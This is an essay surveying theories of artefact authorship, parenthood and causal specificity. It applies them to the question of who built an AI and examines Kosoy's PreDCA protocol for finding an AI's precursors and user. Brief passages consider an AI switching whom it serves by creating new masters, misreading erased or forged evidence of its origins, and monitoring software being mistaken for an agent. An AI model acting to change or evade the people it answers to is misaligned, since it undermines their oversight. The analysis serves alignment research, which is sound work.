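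The philosopher Risto Hilpinen argued in the 1990s that every artefact has an author, and that its existence and some of its features depend on the author's intention to make a thing of a certain kind. Amie Thomasson, also a philosopher, later added that the intention must largely succeed. A chair, for example, is the product of a mostly successful attempt to make a chair by someone who knows roughly what chairs are. On this view, the author's intention has to explain what the object is like. The intentions of the lucky researcher, or of a donor who simply wanted there to be an AI, don't explain what the AI is like.

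Machine learning makes this condition hard to apply, because developers choose the data and the objective but not what the system learns from them. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the end, and ignored the coin when researchers put it elsewhere. A developer who wanted a coin collector would have failed to make one, but would still have built the agent that ignores coins. We can say that the developer succeeded in the intention to make a game-playing agent. But almost any intention succeeds if it is described vaguely enough, and almost none does if it is described precisely enough, so someone has to choose the description before the AI can tell whether its makers succeeded.

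### Too many parents

Arguments about who is a child's parent involve the same mixture of causes and intentions. Fertility treatment can involve two genetic parents, another woman who carries the pregnancy, a doctor who joins the egg and sperm, and a couple who arranges the treatment and will raise the child. Philosophers who disagree about which of these people are parents mostly use "parent" in the moral sense, to mean someone with special duties to the child and rights over its upbringing.

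*Causal theories* hold that people owe care to a child because they caused it to exist. James Lindemann Nelson defended one in 1991 and Jeffrey Blustein another in 1997. Baron (2020), in *A lost cause?*, quotes Nelson's comparison with someone who runs over a neighbour with a motorcycle or smashes her Ming vases and obviously has to put things right. On Nelson's view, people who create a helpless child have a similar obligation. The theory has the advantage of covering people who conceived by accident and never agreed to be parents.

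The but-for test also seems to count many other people as parents. The fertility doctor, the friend who introduced the couple, and the grandparents who kept urging them to have children were all but-for causes of the child. Philosophers call this the *too many parents* problem.

Nelson requires a parent's act to be close to conception and, together with the other parent's act, sufficient for it. Tim Bayne objected in 2003 that grandparents and great-grandparents are necessary causes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation and Sale of Human Eggs and Sperm* (2017) questions whether this objection is fair, since Nelson denies that being a necessary link is enough, and the free acts of later generations plausibly make the earlier ones too remote. Hart and Honoré's rule excludes the ancestor for the same reason. Baron objects more convincingly that when a couple conceives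 through fertility treatment, their acts are not sufficient without the clinician's, so Nelson's test excludes the obvious parents.

Lindsey Porter uses a weaker condition, much like the NESS test, under which a cause need only be a necessary part of a sufficient set. Porter thinks this leaves out midwives, matchmakers and pushy grandparents, but admits it includes fertility doctors. She therefore distinguishes *makers* from *parents*. All makers must ensure that somebody cares for the child, and must step in if nobody does, but the parents are the people who take on the role of parent.

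Hanna (2019), in *Causal parenthood and the ethics of gamete donation*, argues that causal theorists have a promising answer to the problem. As the encyclopedia explains it, people aren't causally responsible when they act for someone else's sake, in something like an employee's relation to an employer, with reasonable assurance that the other person will meet any resulting obligations. For example, an employee whose assigned task causes pollution has no special duty to clean it up if the employer promised to and then did not. This excuses the doctor, but it also excuses egg and sperm donors, who serve the couple in much the same way. Many causal theorists, including Nelson, had used the theory to argue that donors *do* have parental duties, so they can't accept Hanna's answer without giving up that conclusion.

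Baron doubts that any causal theory can succeed. She sets out three criteria:

- *Identification*: the theory must find at least one person with parental obligations.
- *Limits*: it must put clear, plausible limits on who has them, and must not draw those limits arbitrarily.
- *Demandingness*: it must not place unreasonable burdens on people who are not parents, or name as parents people whom it would be very strange to name.

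Baron argues that these lead to two dilemmas. A causal theory can sensibly limit who counts as a parent only by adding a non-causal condition, such as intention or acceptance of the role, and then it is no longer a causal theory. And if causing a child to exist is enough to give someone the heavy duties of a parent, the doctor has those duties too, while if it isn't enough, no one is a parent under the theory. Porter's theory faces both dilemmas, because it counts the doctor among the makers and a maker becomes a parent through a voluntary commitment.

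Baron argues by examining existing theories, mainly Porter's, and calls the dilemmas "potentially insurmountable". She has not proved that no causal relation could correctly separate parents from everyone else, but the history of the debate supports her. *Parenthood and Procreation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) observes that causal theorists who worry about arbitrary chains of causes, such as Giuliana Fuscaldo, end up looking for a theory of agency, which leads them back towards intention.

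### Intended parents and plural grounds

The legal scholar John Hill proposed in 1991 that a child's parents are the people who set out to have and raise it. He imagined a couple who recruit an egg donor, a sperm donor and a woman to carry the pregnancy. Hill called the couple the "prime movers" and pointed out that they could have replaced any of the other three, but that there would have been no child without the couple.

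Bayne and Kolers (2003) reply in *Toward a Pluralist Account of Parenthood* that eager grandparents who orchestrate their daughter's pregnancy can also be prime movers, and this does not make them parents. They also find a mistake in Hill's argument. The couple could have used other donors, but they would then have had a different child, so the actual donors were but-for causes of the child who exists. We could easily make the same mistake about an AI by confusing this exact system with another of its kind.

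Intention is not necessary for parenthood either, since people who conceive by accident are parents. The encyclopedia also describes a couple who plan to give their baby up for adoption but change their minds fifteen minutes after the birth. It would be odd to say that for those fifteen minutes they were no more the baby's parents than anyone else.

Bayne and Kolers conclude that genetic parenthood, pregnancy, long-term care and sometimes intention may each be enough to make someone a parent, and that none is necessary. Under their *parity principle*, whatever makes one person a parent should, biology permitting, make anyone a parent. They suggest that these all matter because each is a way of causing a child to exist or to survive, but admit that they have no account of the "right way" of causing one.

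This pluralism can give one child many parents. *Naturalizing Parenthood* notes that if genes and pregnancy are each sufficient for parenthood, the egg donor and the surrogate are both parents, but if both are necessary, a child whose genetic and gestational mothers differ has no parents. The people involved tend to prefer whichever theory gives the result they want. Egg donors told the sociologist Rene Almeling that they gave "just an egg" and that carrying the child is what counts. Surrogates say that the child belongs to the people who supplied the genes. An outsider who wanted an AI's service could just as easily decide that their own contribution was the essential one.

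The law professor Gregg Strauss gives causation a smaller role. In *Parents by Procreation* (2025), he accepts that people who create a needy child have a special duty to ensure that it receives care. But if someone else is willing to provide that care, the people who created the child need not raise it and have no right to. Similarly, someone who pushes a person into a river can't object when a stranger rescues that person. According to the publisher's description of Strauss's *Reconstructing Parentage*, nobody has a natural right or duty to be a parent, but the community must ensure that every child has a parent. On this view, the law should give genetics, procreation, care and intention each a limited role in deciding who that parent is.

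### From children to AI

Much of this debate depends on what a child needs. Baron wants a short list of parents partly because only a few people can give a child close daily attention. That reason doesn't apply to an AI, which could take instructions from a thousand people, though the list of its creators still needs a limit that is not arbitrary. Baron's second dilemma is about how heavy a duty a person can acquire by causing someone to exist. It also loses its force for an AI, because calling an engineer the builder need not impose any duty, let alone the eighteen years of work an embryologist might owe as a parent.

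Causal theorists argue that people who make a needy creature owe it something, whereas an AI told to serve its builders would owe something to them. The principle about motorcycles and Ming vases may explain why a lab should pay for damage its AI does, but it gives the AI no reason to obey the lab. Blustein held that parents have rights only so that they can carry out their responsibilities. A similar principle would give builders only as much authority over an AI as they needed to keep it safe.

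Some philosophers think that donors begin as parents and then transfer their duties to the couple. Transferring duties doesn't change who built something, so a company that buys an AI becomes its owner but not its builder. On other theories, a child should go to whoever would raise it best. Applying these theories to an AI might identify a good supervisor, but that supervisor need not have helped make it.

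Only one part of Hanna's reply carries over, the exemption for people who act on an employer's behalf. The other part, the assurance that somebody else will meet the obligations, matters only if there are obligations. The exemption excludes contractors who label data and the technician who presses the key. But it also excludes the engineers and the lead researcher, who are employees too, unless the lead researcher also owns the lab. The builder would then be the company itself, or whoever controls it.

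Baron's first dilemma is less of a problem for an AI's designer than for a philosopher defending a theory, because the designer doesn't need a purely causal test. The designer could require both that a person was part of a cause and that they meant to make the AI. In practice, though, motives are much harder to check than deliveries of chips, and the investor's example shows that even when a motive is fully known, the answer can depend on the model.

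The parity principle applies unchanged to builders. If designing the system makes one person a builder, it makes the retired designer one too, and if supplying money is enough for V1, it is enough for V2. Pluralism also fits the ordinary use of "builder", since someone can help build an AI by designing it, training it or directing the work. But Bayne and Kolers' "litmus test" for any account of the right kind of causing is whether it includes genetic and gestational parents. They could use this test because they already knew who those parents were, whereas an AI trying to find its builders has no list of known builders to check its answer against.

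## How finely a person shaped the AI

A designer's ancestor, by having a child, helps to determine whether an AI exists. The designer also determines what the AI is like, because a different design would have produced a system with different abilities and habits. Perhaps an AI's builders are the people whose choices its features depend on in detail. This fits the view that an artefact's author explains what the object is like, and it can be applied without finding out what the author wanted.

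### Influence

Lewis at first identified causes by asking what would have happened without them. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), he asked what would have happened if a cause had happened slightly differently. An *alteration* of an event is an exact version of it or a close substitute, such as a bottle shattering a moment later than it did. C *influences* E if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of C (C₁, C₂ and so on) would have led to corresponding alterations of E (E₁, E₂ and so on) that are not all the same.

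If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Lewis applies the same idea to the sergeant and the major who both shout "Advance!" to soldiers. If the major had shouted "Retreat!" instead, the soldiers would have retreated, but if only the sergeant had, they would still have advanced.

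The but-for test leaves out a designer who has an understudy, but this test counts her as having influenced the AI, because the AI would have been different if she had chosen a different design.

Influence comes in degrees, which depend on how many alterations of the cause we consider, how varied they are, and how much the effect changes with them. Lewis counted anything joined to the effect by a chain of influence as a cause, and did not use these degrees to exclude remote causes. To separate the designer from the ancestor, we have to compare how much each directly influenced the AI and ignore the chains.

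Without chains, though, a designer can count as having no influence at all. Suppose an investor wants one particular design and would have overruled any other. The designer independently chooses that design, so the investor does nothing. No change to her choice would have changed the AI, even though the lab followed her plans exactly. Lewis discusses a similar case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist would have taken control of a man's brain if the man had been about to misbehave. Lewis uses a chain to make the man's own brain state a cause of what he did. *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation* (Jovanovic 2025) uses cases of this type to argue against Lewis's theory. A chain would make the designer a cause of the AI again, but it would also make the ancestor one.

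### Whether genes are special

Biologists and philosophers have had a similar argument about organisms. An organism needs its genes, but it also needs enzymes, cell structures and a suitable environment. Biologists often say that the genes carry the information and the rest of the cell merely reads it. Supporters of *developmental systems theory* object that the other factors are just as necessary, and that parents pass many of them on too. Their view that genes have no special status among these causes is called the *causal parity thesis*.

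*Causes that Make a Difference* (Waters 2007) replied that some causes account for the differences we actually find. In a classic experiment on fruit flies, eye colour depended on many things, but only one gene varied among the flies, and it explained all the variation in colour. Waters calls such a cause *the actual difference maker* for that trait in that population. A cause that could have changed the trait but didn't vary is only a potential difference maker.

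Suppose the population is all the AIs that one lab has trained. They share a founder, a lead researcher and the ancestor A, but their designs differ. The designer's choice is therefore an actual difference maker, and A's having a child is not. Unfortunately, the founder and the lead researcher are excluded too, because they are also the same for every AI in the population. If the population is instead the AIs of every lab, the lead researcher varies and counts again, but the lead researcher's grandmother also varies and counts.

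Which causes get selected thus depends heavily on the choice of population. Northcott (2009) makes this objection to Waters in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*. Waters held that choosing a population only specifies the effect we want to explain, but Northcott argues that it also limits which values of the causes we consider. Lacking a certain protein might also have changed a fly's eye colour, but no fly in the experiment lacked it, so the gene was the only candidate cause.

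Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, raises a further difficulty about single events. A single event has no population, so nothing in it can be an actual difference maker. In one of Weber's examples, the cells that turn into red blood cells make only haemoglobin, so their genes make no actual difference to which protein they produce. Biologists still describe the genes' role there in the usual way. Waters can reply that other cells do vary, but that reply is less useful to an AI that wants to know who built it in particular.

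Waters also relied on a second property, *causal specificity*. A cause is highly specific if it has many possible values and nearly every value produces a different effect. The idea comes from Lewis's concept of influence. Woodward developed it further in 2010 and dropped the restriction to alterations that are "not too distant". Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* illustrates specificity with a light dimmer, which gives finer control than an ordinary switch. The designer seems to have had this finer kind of control over the AI, while the ancestor had only on-or-off control.

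### Measuring specificity in bits

*Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) puts a number on this using *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. We measure uncertainty in bits. If an AI could have turned out in two equally likely ways, one yes-or-no question settles which, so our uncertainty is 1 bit. With four ways we need two questions, and with eight we need three. For *n* equally likely ways, the uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits.

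If some outcomes are likelier than others, we are less uncertain, because we can often guess. The general formula, called *entropy*, is

H(*E*) = −Σ *p*(*e*) log₂ *p*(*e*)

summed over the possible outcomes *e*. Two outcomes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

The specificity of a cause *C* for an effect *E* is the amount by which setting *C* reduces our uncertainty about *E*:

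I(*E*; *Ĉ*) = H(*E*) − H(*E* | *Ĉ*)

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the value of *C*. The hat on *C* means that its value is set by an intervention. Without the intervention, the measure would give high scores to people who had no effect on the AI. A journalist's notes on a lab may contain a lot of information about its AI, but rewriting the notes would not change the AI. Simoes (2024) likewise warns that ordinary mutual information can mislead when two things have a common cause.

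In biology, genes don't always score highest on this measure. When an animal cell copies a gene into RNA, it cuts out some pieces and joins up the rest, and it can often do this in several ways. RNA from one fruit fly gene, *Dscam*, can be cut and joined in 38,016 ways, each of which can give a different protein. Griffiths and colleagues calculated 15.2 bits for this cutting and joining in the neurons of a fly's brain, but 0 bits for the DNA, because they assumed all the neurons had the same DNA. For a family of about 100 vertebrate genes with about 150 versions each, they calculated 7.2 bits for the cutting and joining and 6.6 bits for the DNA. As Weber notes, they treated all the versions as equally common, because nobody had data on how common each was.

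### The designer, the ancestor and the seed

Suppose a designer chooses among eight equally likely designs, each producing a different AI. Before we know the choice, our uncertainty about the AI is 3 bits. Learning the choice reduces it to 0, so the designer scores 3 bits.

The ancestor either has a child or does not, and there is an AI only in the first case. This choice scores at most 1 bit, when both options are equally likely. If the ancestor was 90 per cent likely to have a child, the score is 0.47 bits. Biologists make a similar distinction between causes that *instruct* and causes that merely *permit*. Calcott (2017), *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, gives the example of a protein whose presence starts the growth of a whole body part without determining its form.

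The measure separates the two people well, but a lead researcher who orders the AI and leaves every detail to others can't score higher than the ancestor, because the researcher also has only two options. The same is true of an investor who either pays or refuses.

A training run usually starts from random weights, which the software generates from a single number called the *random seed*. If there are 2³² possible seeds (about 4.3 billion) and each would give different weights, the choice of seed scores 32 bits. Ann, who typed the first number that came into her head, then scores more than ten times as high as the designer.

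The seed's score depends on describing the AI by its exact weights. If we describe the AI by its behaviour instead, the seed scores 0 bits when every seed produces the same behaviour, and about 0.01 bits when one seed in a thousand ruins the run and the rest make no difference. The designer still scores 3 bits if the eight designs all behave differently.

Behaviour can't be the whole answer, because the number of bits doesn't reflect how much the differences matter. Somebody who picks the colour of the chat window from 16.7 million shades scores 24 bits if we include the window in the AI's behaviour, while somebody who decides whether the AI will help people make weapons scores 1. We could leave out trivial differences, but then someone has to decide which ones are trivial.

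A different kind of specificity might help with the ancestor. Bourrat points out in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* that "specificity" covers at least two concepts, and that most measures based on information theory capture only one of them. Woodward's second sense is about how close a relationship comes to one cause having one effect. The ancestor's child affected thousands of descendants and everything they did, so the AI was only one of very many effects, whereas a designer's plans may have affected little else. But by this standard, an electrician who made one cable for this AI and nothing else is more of a builder than a researcher whose ideas went into a hundred other systems.

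### Influence without control

The ancestor scored low because we gave them only two options, and any real person has far more. Tiny delays can change who is later conceived, so suppose that each second at which the ancestor could have left home on a certain day would have led to different people and eventually to a different AI. Choosing among the 86,400 seconds in that day then gives up to 16.4 bits.

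| What we vary | Number of options | Bits, comparing exact weights | Bits, comparing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's choice of design | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Whether the ancestor has a child | 2 | Up to 1 | Up to 1 |
| The seed | 2³² | 32 | About 0.01 |
| The second at which the ancestor leaves home | 86,400 | Up to 16.4 | Up to 16.4 |

Comparing behaviour rules out the seed but not the ancestor's walk, because changing the walk would have led to different people building an AI that behaves differently.

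Lewis noticed a small version of this problem. A distant planet's gravity slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock, and therefore how the bottle shatters. If such slight changes are enough for causation, almost everything that came before the shattering is one of its causes. Lewis replied that we can neglect such tiny differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. That is reasonable for a rock in flight, but over a thousand years a tiny difference can lead to a different population.

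Still, the ancestor could not have used the walk to choose an AI. An example with eight possible AIs, numbered 0 to 7, shows how the measure can take account of this. The ancestor and a stranger each perform an act, also numbered 0 to 7, and the resulting AI's number is the remainder when we divide the sum of their two numbers by 8. If we hold the stranger's number fixed at 3, each of the ancestor's acts gives a different AI, so the score is 3 bits. If the stranger's number is equally likely to be any of the eight, all eight AIs are equally likely whatever the ancestor does, so the score is 0.

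One possible fix is to let whatever the person did not know vary, with the probabilities the person would have given it, instead of holding everything else fixed. The ancestor's score then falls to almost nothing, both for the walk and for having a child. So does Ann's score for the seed, because she did not know which seed would give which weights. A designer who knew what each design would do keeps all 3 bits. This fix also agrees with how people seem to judge causes. Woodward argues in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* that we tend to treat a causal claim as defective or nonstandard if it depends heavily on the surrounding circumstances.

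This measure tends to give machine learning designers low scores, because they often can't predict what they will get. Suppose each of the eight designs gives the intended result half the time, and otherwise one of the other seven results at random. The designer's score drops from 3 bits to 0.6. A researcher trying eight completely unfamiliar designs scores 0.

A good answer to this is that people can control a thing without predicting it. The researcher can train all eight systems, test them and keep the one that behaves as she wants. If we vary the behaviour she is looking for, rather than the design she tries first, she again scores 3 bits. An ancestor could not test the result and try again. But this version measures how the AI depends on people's aims, so it requires evidence about those aims after all.

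Control also has the same problems with secrecy and outsiders as degree of blame. The engineer who thought the software was for forecasting the weather had no control over the AI in this sense. A regulator who could impose any combination of ten yes-or-no conditions, and knew that the lab would obey, would have 10 bits of control, more than three times the designer's score, even though regulating a product in detail is not the same as building it.

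### Which alternatives to count

All these scores depend on what a person might have done instead and how likely each alternative was. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is not well defined without such probabilities. These probabilities can even reverse the simple comparison that favoured the designer. When the ancestor's and the designer's choices both vary, the design makes a difference only if there is somebody to order the AI. If the ancestor had an even chance of having a child, the designer scores 1.5 bits and the ancestor 1. If the chance was one in four, the designer scores 0.75 bits and the ancestor 0.81.

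Using the designer's real probabilities can also, oddly, give a skilled designer a lower score than someone who chooses at random. Suppose a designer is 97 per cent likely to choose the best of eight designs, with the remaining 3 per cent split evenly among the other seven. She scores about 0.28 bits, while a colleague who chooses by rolling an eight-sided die scores 3 bits. We could avoid this by treating all the options as equally likely, but then we have to decide which options to list.

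If the measure counts every physically possible action, almost anyone can get an enormous score for specificity. A worker at the power station could in principle have disturbed the current at exactly the right moments to corrupt the computers' memory and write any weights. Biology has an equally far-fetched case, in which somebody keeps changing the molecules that match genetic code to the building blocks of proteins. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* concludes from this case that specificity alone cannot make genes special.

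Weber proposes counting only *biologically normal* interventions, which have a non-negligible chance of happening naturally and leave the rest of the organism working normally. A mutation in one letter of DNA qualifies, but the constantly changing molecules do not. A similar rule for AI would exclude the disturbed current but not the ancestor's walk, since leaving home a minute later is normal, so we would still need to require control.

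Even with both requirements, somebody has to decide how much the alternatives may differ from what happened. Lewis discusses a fielder who catches a ball that was heading for a thick wall with a window behind it. Whether the catch kept the window unbroken depends on whether we consider the possibility that the ball clears the wall, and Lewis says we "may be in a mood to think so" or may not. The same problem arises for V1, an investor. If we consider only paying or refusing, V1 has at most 1 bit. If we also consider the conditions V1 could have attached to the money, V1 may have as many bits as the designer.

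Deciding first what we want to know may not settle the list of alternatives. The philosopher Lauren Ross holds that once scientists have set their aims, the facts determine which causes serve them. In *Causal selection in context* (2025), Margaret Farrell replies that the aims themselves depend on which causes earlier research has taught scientists to look for and control. Limiting the alternatives to "reasonable engineering choices" raises a similar problem, because it already assumes that the builders are engineers.

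## PreDCA, a proposal to find an AI's precursors

Kosoy proposed the PreDCA protocol (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) in 2022. An AI that follows it considers many hypotheses about the world and, under each one, looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. The protocol puts no limit on what a person might have done instead of what they did. The AI then sorts its precursors into kinds and acts on some combination of what the human ones want.

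Kosoy's goal was to make an AI that reliably helps people, not to explain what "builder" means. But PreDCA is still a detailed attempt to let an AI work out where it came from, without needing a record of what anyone intended.

### Which programs the world is running

The usual mathematical model of an intelligent agent separates the agent from its environment. The agent receives observations and sends out actions, but the model assumes the agent's existence and so can't represent who made the agent. PreDCA is based on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel that describes the world from the outside, with the AI as one part of it.

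Each hypothesis in this theory covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the universe is running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. A calculator that shows 56 for 7 × 8 is running a multiplication program, because if that program had given 54, the screen would show 54.

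The test for whether the universe is running a program can also give a probability. Suppose a lamp is on 90 per cent of the time if the program outputs 1, and 10 per cent of the time if it outputs 0. The two cases overlap by 20 per cent, so there is at least an 80 per cent chance that the universe is running the program. An AI exists if its code runs anywhere, and the number of copies makes no difference. Kosoy argues that there is no clear boundary between two servers in one room and a single computer that does every calculation twice to catch errors.

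The theory treats people as programs too. A person's inputs are what they see and hear, and their outputs are what they do. This should help with the problem of changing concepts, since an AI that stops describing the world in terms of atoms can still try to work out which programs are running.

To decide which programs are agents, the AI looks for a goal that the program serves unusually well. For a program *H* and a goal *U*, it calculates

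*g*(*H* | *U*) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy serves *U* at least as well as *H* does]

where a *policy* is a complete rule for what to do after any possible series of observations. It then subtracts the number of bits needed to describe *U*. Suppose someone makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices. They serve the goal "make exactly these 1,000 choices" perfectly, which scores 1,000 bits, but describing that goal usually takes about 1,000 bits as well, so nothing is left. If only one random policy in 2¹⁰⁰ would have served the goal "get home quickly" as well as they did, and describing it takes 20 bits, 80 bits are left. A program with enough bits left over counts as an agent, though someone has to decide how many are enough.

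The boundary of a person is also unclear. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) asks whether a human's outputs are muscle movements or electrical signals at the edge of the brain, and whether an inner monologue counts. She hopes a more developed version of the theory will answer these questions.

### Anyone who could have stopped it

Let *G* be the AI, *H* another agent and Θ a hypothesis about the world. *H* is a precursor of *G* under Θ if there is some policy σ such that *G*'s code would not have run had *H* followed σ.

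Kosoy's definition resembles the but-for test, which compares what somebody did with not doing it, but allows a comparison with anything else they could have done. It therefore counts builders whom the but-for test misses. Ann is a precursor even though Bo stood ready to replace her, because she could have deleted the code and all the backups. Every engineer in the training-run model is also a precursor, however many spare colleagues the lab hired.

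But Bo could also have deleted the code. The standby supplier F2, which all the Halpern–Pearl definitions exclude, could have sabotaged F1's shipment and then refused to send its own chips. The regulator could have refused the permit, and the neighbour could have burned down the data centre. Kosoy's definition depends only on what people were able to do, so it gives an engineer who worked on the AI for two years the same status as a courier who once had the chance to destroy the only copy of the code.

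A person can be a precursor without having known how to stop the AI. Suppose that typing a certain eight-digit number into a keypad wipes every computer at the lab, and that a cleaner who doesn't know the number works beside the keypad. Typing that number is still one of the cleaner's possible policies, so the precursor definition does not exclude the cleaner, although degree of blame would.

A policy covers an agent's whole life, so people from the distant past are precursors as well. The ancestor A could have had no children. The trader who kept an engineer's ancestor haggling until dark in 3,000 BCE could have packed up early. In either case, different people would have been born, and almost certainly none of them would have written exactly this code. If wolves are agents, a wolf that could have eaten the trader is a precursor too. Kosoy recognized how wide the definition is and later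 proposed a way to narrow it, so that the AI would not have to assist every human who ever lived, "and maybe some hominids".

A full definition would also have to specify the minimum probability that a policy would prevent the AI, because a saboteur might be caught. Kosoy set aside some questions about probability, such as what to do if *H* only probably exists.

The definition does exclude agents that exist only because of something the AI did, so an AI can't change whom it serves by creating a new master. Changing the existing humans doesn't work either, because the AI has to serve them as they were before it started.

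It might still be misled about the past. A reader asked Martín Soto, who wrote a summary and a critique of PreDCA in 2022, about erased and fake evidence. Soto replied that tampering leaves physical traces, and that an AI capable enough to be dangerous should notice them. The reader wondered whether enough traces always survive. Soto's answer is reasonable for a forged photograph, but less convincing for an event that left little evidence, such as a conversation nobody recorded.

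### When the AI already knows who made it

Kosoy noticed that under this definition, the AI may fail to detect *H* as a precursor if a hypothesis already implies that *H* creates *G*.

The reason is how the theory handles "what if" questions. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so the AI can leave a question open without choosing a probability for the answer, which is called *Knightian uncertainty*. To find out what would have happened if *H* had followed σ, the AI discards the distributions that conflict with *H* following σ and looks at those that remain.

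Consider a hypothesis that leaves open whether the lead researcher L orders the training run. Either L gives the order and the AI exists, or L doesn't and there is no AI. If we suppose that L refuses, only the second possibility remains, so L is a precursor. But if L definitely gives the order under the hypothesis, no possibilities remain when we suppose that L refuses, so there is no answer to whether the AI would have existed.

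This failure means that an AI that learned its own history in enough detail might stop detecting the people who made it. The Halpern–Pearl definitions avoid the problem because an intervention can remove L's order no matter how certain it was.

Leaving the question completely open also causes trouble. Agents in this theory plan for the worst case a hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis allows that L never created the AI, whatever the AI is like, then in the worst case the AI doesn't exist and can't achieve anything. The AI may then behave as if the hypothesis were false.

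Kosoy gives two reasons why detection might work anyway. First, the theory favours simple hypotheses, and a hypothesis that fixes all of L's choices may take so much longer to describe that the AI gives it very little weight. Second, L's decision may depend on how the AI would behave, as when L orders the run only after predicting that the AI will be useful, and she thinks the definition works in that case.

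She also proposed a fix called *soft counterfactuals*. The AI would consider *coarsenings* of a hypothesis, which are vaguer versions that allow everything the original allows and more. The hypothesis that leaves L's order open is a coarsening of the one that specifies it, so L becomes detectable again. At first Kosoy suggested using only coarsenings that are not much more complex to describe than the original. In a later version, the AI takes all the coarsenings, weights them by simplicity, applies the supposition to the whole collection and rescales what is left.

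Under the later version, nobody has to choose what to leave open. With the Halpern–Pearl definition, a modeller could exclude an investor from the causes by adding a single variable. But how simple a hypothesis is depends partly on the language used to describe it, and Kosoy sketched the method without working through an example. It is therefore hard to know whether the method would leave open L's choice, the choices of everyone in the lab, or something stranger.

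Another of her sketches reuses the test for whether a program is running. The AI would check whether a different output from *H* would change which programs the universe is running, rather than how the physical world looks. If it would change whether *G* runs, *H* had an effect on *G*'s existence. Kosoy found two natural ways to write this down and was not sure which was correct.

### Sorting the precursors

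In the classification step, the AI labels each precursor benign, malign or irrelevant. It is supposed to label humans benign, and animals and earlier AIs irrelevant. It discards any hypothesis containing a precursor that is definitely none of these. One purpose of this rule is to reject hypotheses in which a hostile agent is running the AI in a simulation.

The AI would sort precursors by how well they pursue their goals and how much computing power they have, perhaps using a rough model of the human brain. Kosoy listed this classifier among her main concerns. She had no concrete plan for building it and thought it would need knowledge from outside computer science.

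Even a perfect classifier would do little to help find the builders, because it sorts agents by what kind of thing they are. It removes the wolf but keeps the trader, the neighbour and the cleaner. It also removes any earlier AI, even one that wrote most of the code, because the designer classed earlier AIs as irrelevant.

The assistance step then combines the goals of all the remaining humans. Kosoy suggested putting their utility functions on a common scale and aggregating them, or letting each hypothesis vote on what the AI should do, with more votes for more probable hypotheses. Neither method gives an engineer's wishes more weight than the trader's.

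### Finding the user

Kosoy proposed narrowing the list by looking for the *user*, the person the AI interacts with most closely. This method requires a way to tell whether one agent can affect another. We imagine the first agent acting at random at some moment, and measure the mutual information between that action and what the second agent later observes. If the mutual information is high enough, the first agent's action is in the second agent's causal past.

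The method uses this measure to build two cones. The *future cone* contains everything the AI can affect from the moment it starts. The *past cone* contains everything that can affect the AI by some later time *t*. Someone in both cones has been affected by the AI and can still affect it before *t*. Roughly, the user is the precursor who is in both cones at the smallest *t*.

Suppose the AI first runs on a terminal at the lab. A tester, hired that morning, reads its first message and replies. The tester phones L, who sends back an instruction. The investor V1 receives weekly reports, and the retired designer has lost touch with everyone.

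| Person | Precursor? | Smallest *t* | Builder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester | Yes | 3 seconds | No |
| L, the lead researcher | Yes | 10 minutes | Yes |
| V1, an investor | Yes | 7 days | Arguably |
| The retired designer | Yes | Never | Yes |
| A, the ancestor | Yes | Never | No |

The AI can't affect anyone who died before it started, so this method excludes William the Conqueror without a rule about the last ten years. The method also excludes the cleaner and the neighbour, unless they are in the room.

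But PreDCA also excludes the designer, for the same reason it excludes the ancestor, and it selects the tester. The requirement to be a precursor adds almost nothing here, because anyone sitting at the terminal could have stopped the AI from starting by smashing the terminal. The method therefore selects whoever interacts most closely with the running AI, even if that person didn't help build it. This suits Kosoy's purpose, which was to find a user, but it doesn't answer "Who made this AI?"

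Time alone may not be enough to find even the user. The user can see every character the AI displays, but the AI's sensors pick up only some of what the user does. Kosoy therefore suggested fixing *t* at a value for which only the user is expected to be in both cones, and choosing the agent who stays in them at the highest threshold of mutual information.

For example, suppose the user presses one of 32 equally likely keys and the AI records it correctly. The key carries 5 bits. A colleague across the room is equally likely to stand up or stay seated, and a blurry camera gets this right nine times out of ten, which gives about 0.53 bits. If both of them can see the screen, a threshold of 1 bit selects only the user, while a threshold of 0.5 bits also selects the colleague. But if a technician in the next room watches the same screen and can send the AI any of 256 equally likely commands,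 the technician has 8 bits, more than the user.

The designer has to choose both *t* and the threshold. In a carefully arranged room, this choice may not be very arbitrary. If the user replies within seconds and everyone else takes at least ten minutes, any *t* between those times gives the same result. But the designer created that gap by arranging the room, and so in effect chose who would be identified as the user. Kosoy also says to choose a *t* at which we expect to find only the user, which requires already knowing who the user is.

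The room also has to be free of other agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy warns that a badly chosen threshold for agency could produce "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a reference to the film in which an insect gets into a scientist's machine and ruins his experiment. A modern lab might have monitoring software that reads each word the AI produces and can interrupt it within milliseconds. If that software counts as an agent, it is closer to the AI than any human.

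### Soto's critique

Soto questioned whether the theory detects running programs. Suppose one program looks for a contradiction in a set of axioms and another looks for a proof that there isn't one. If one succeeds, the other can't. So even if the universe is running only the first, a different output from the second would imply a different world, and the test would count both as running. Soto concluded that the test finds the programs the universe *has information about*, which may include programs it is not running.

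This could matter for precursors because the AI might detect people who never existed. Kosoy responded to a related example by arguing that a person's existence involves many computations, including everything the person would do, so a world that contains only one bit of information about somebody doesn't contain that person. This handles simple cases, but an accurate enough digital copy of a person would count as that person.

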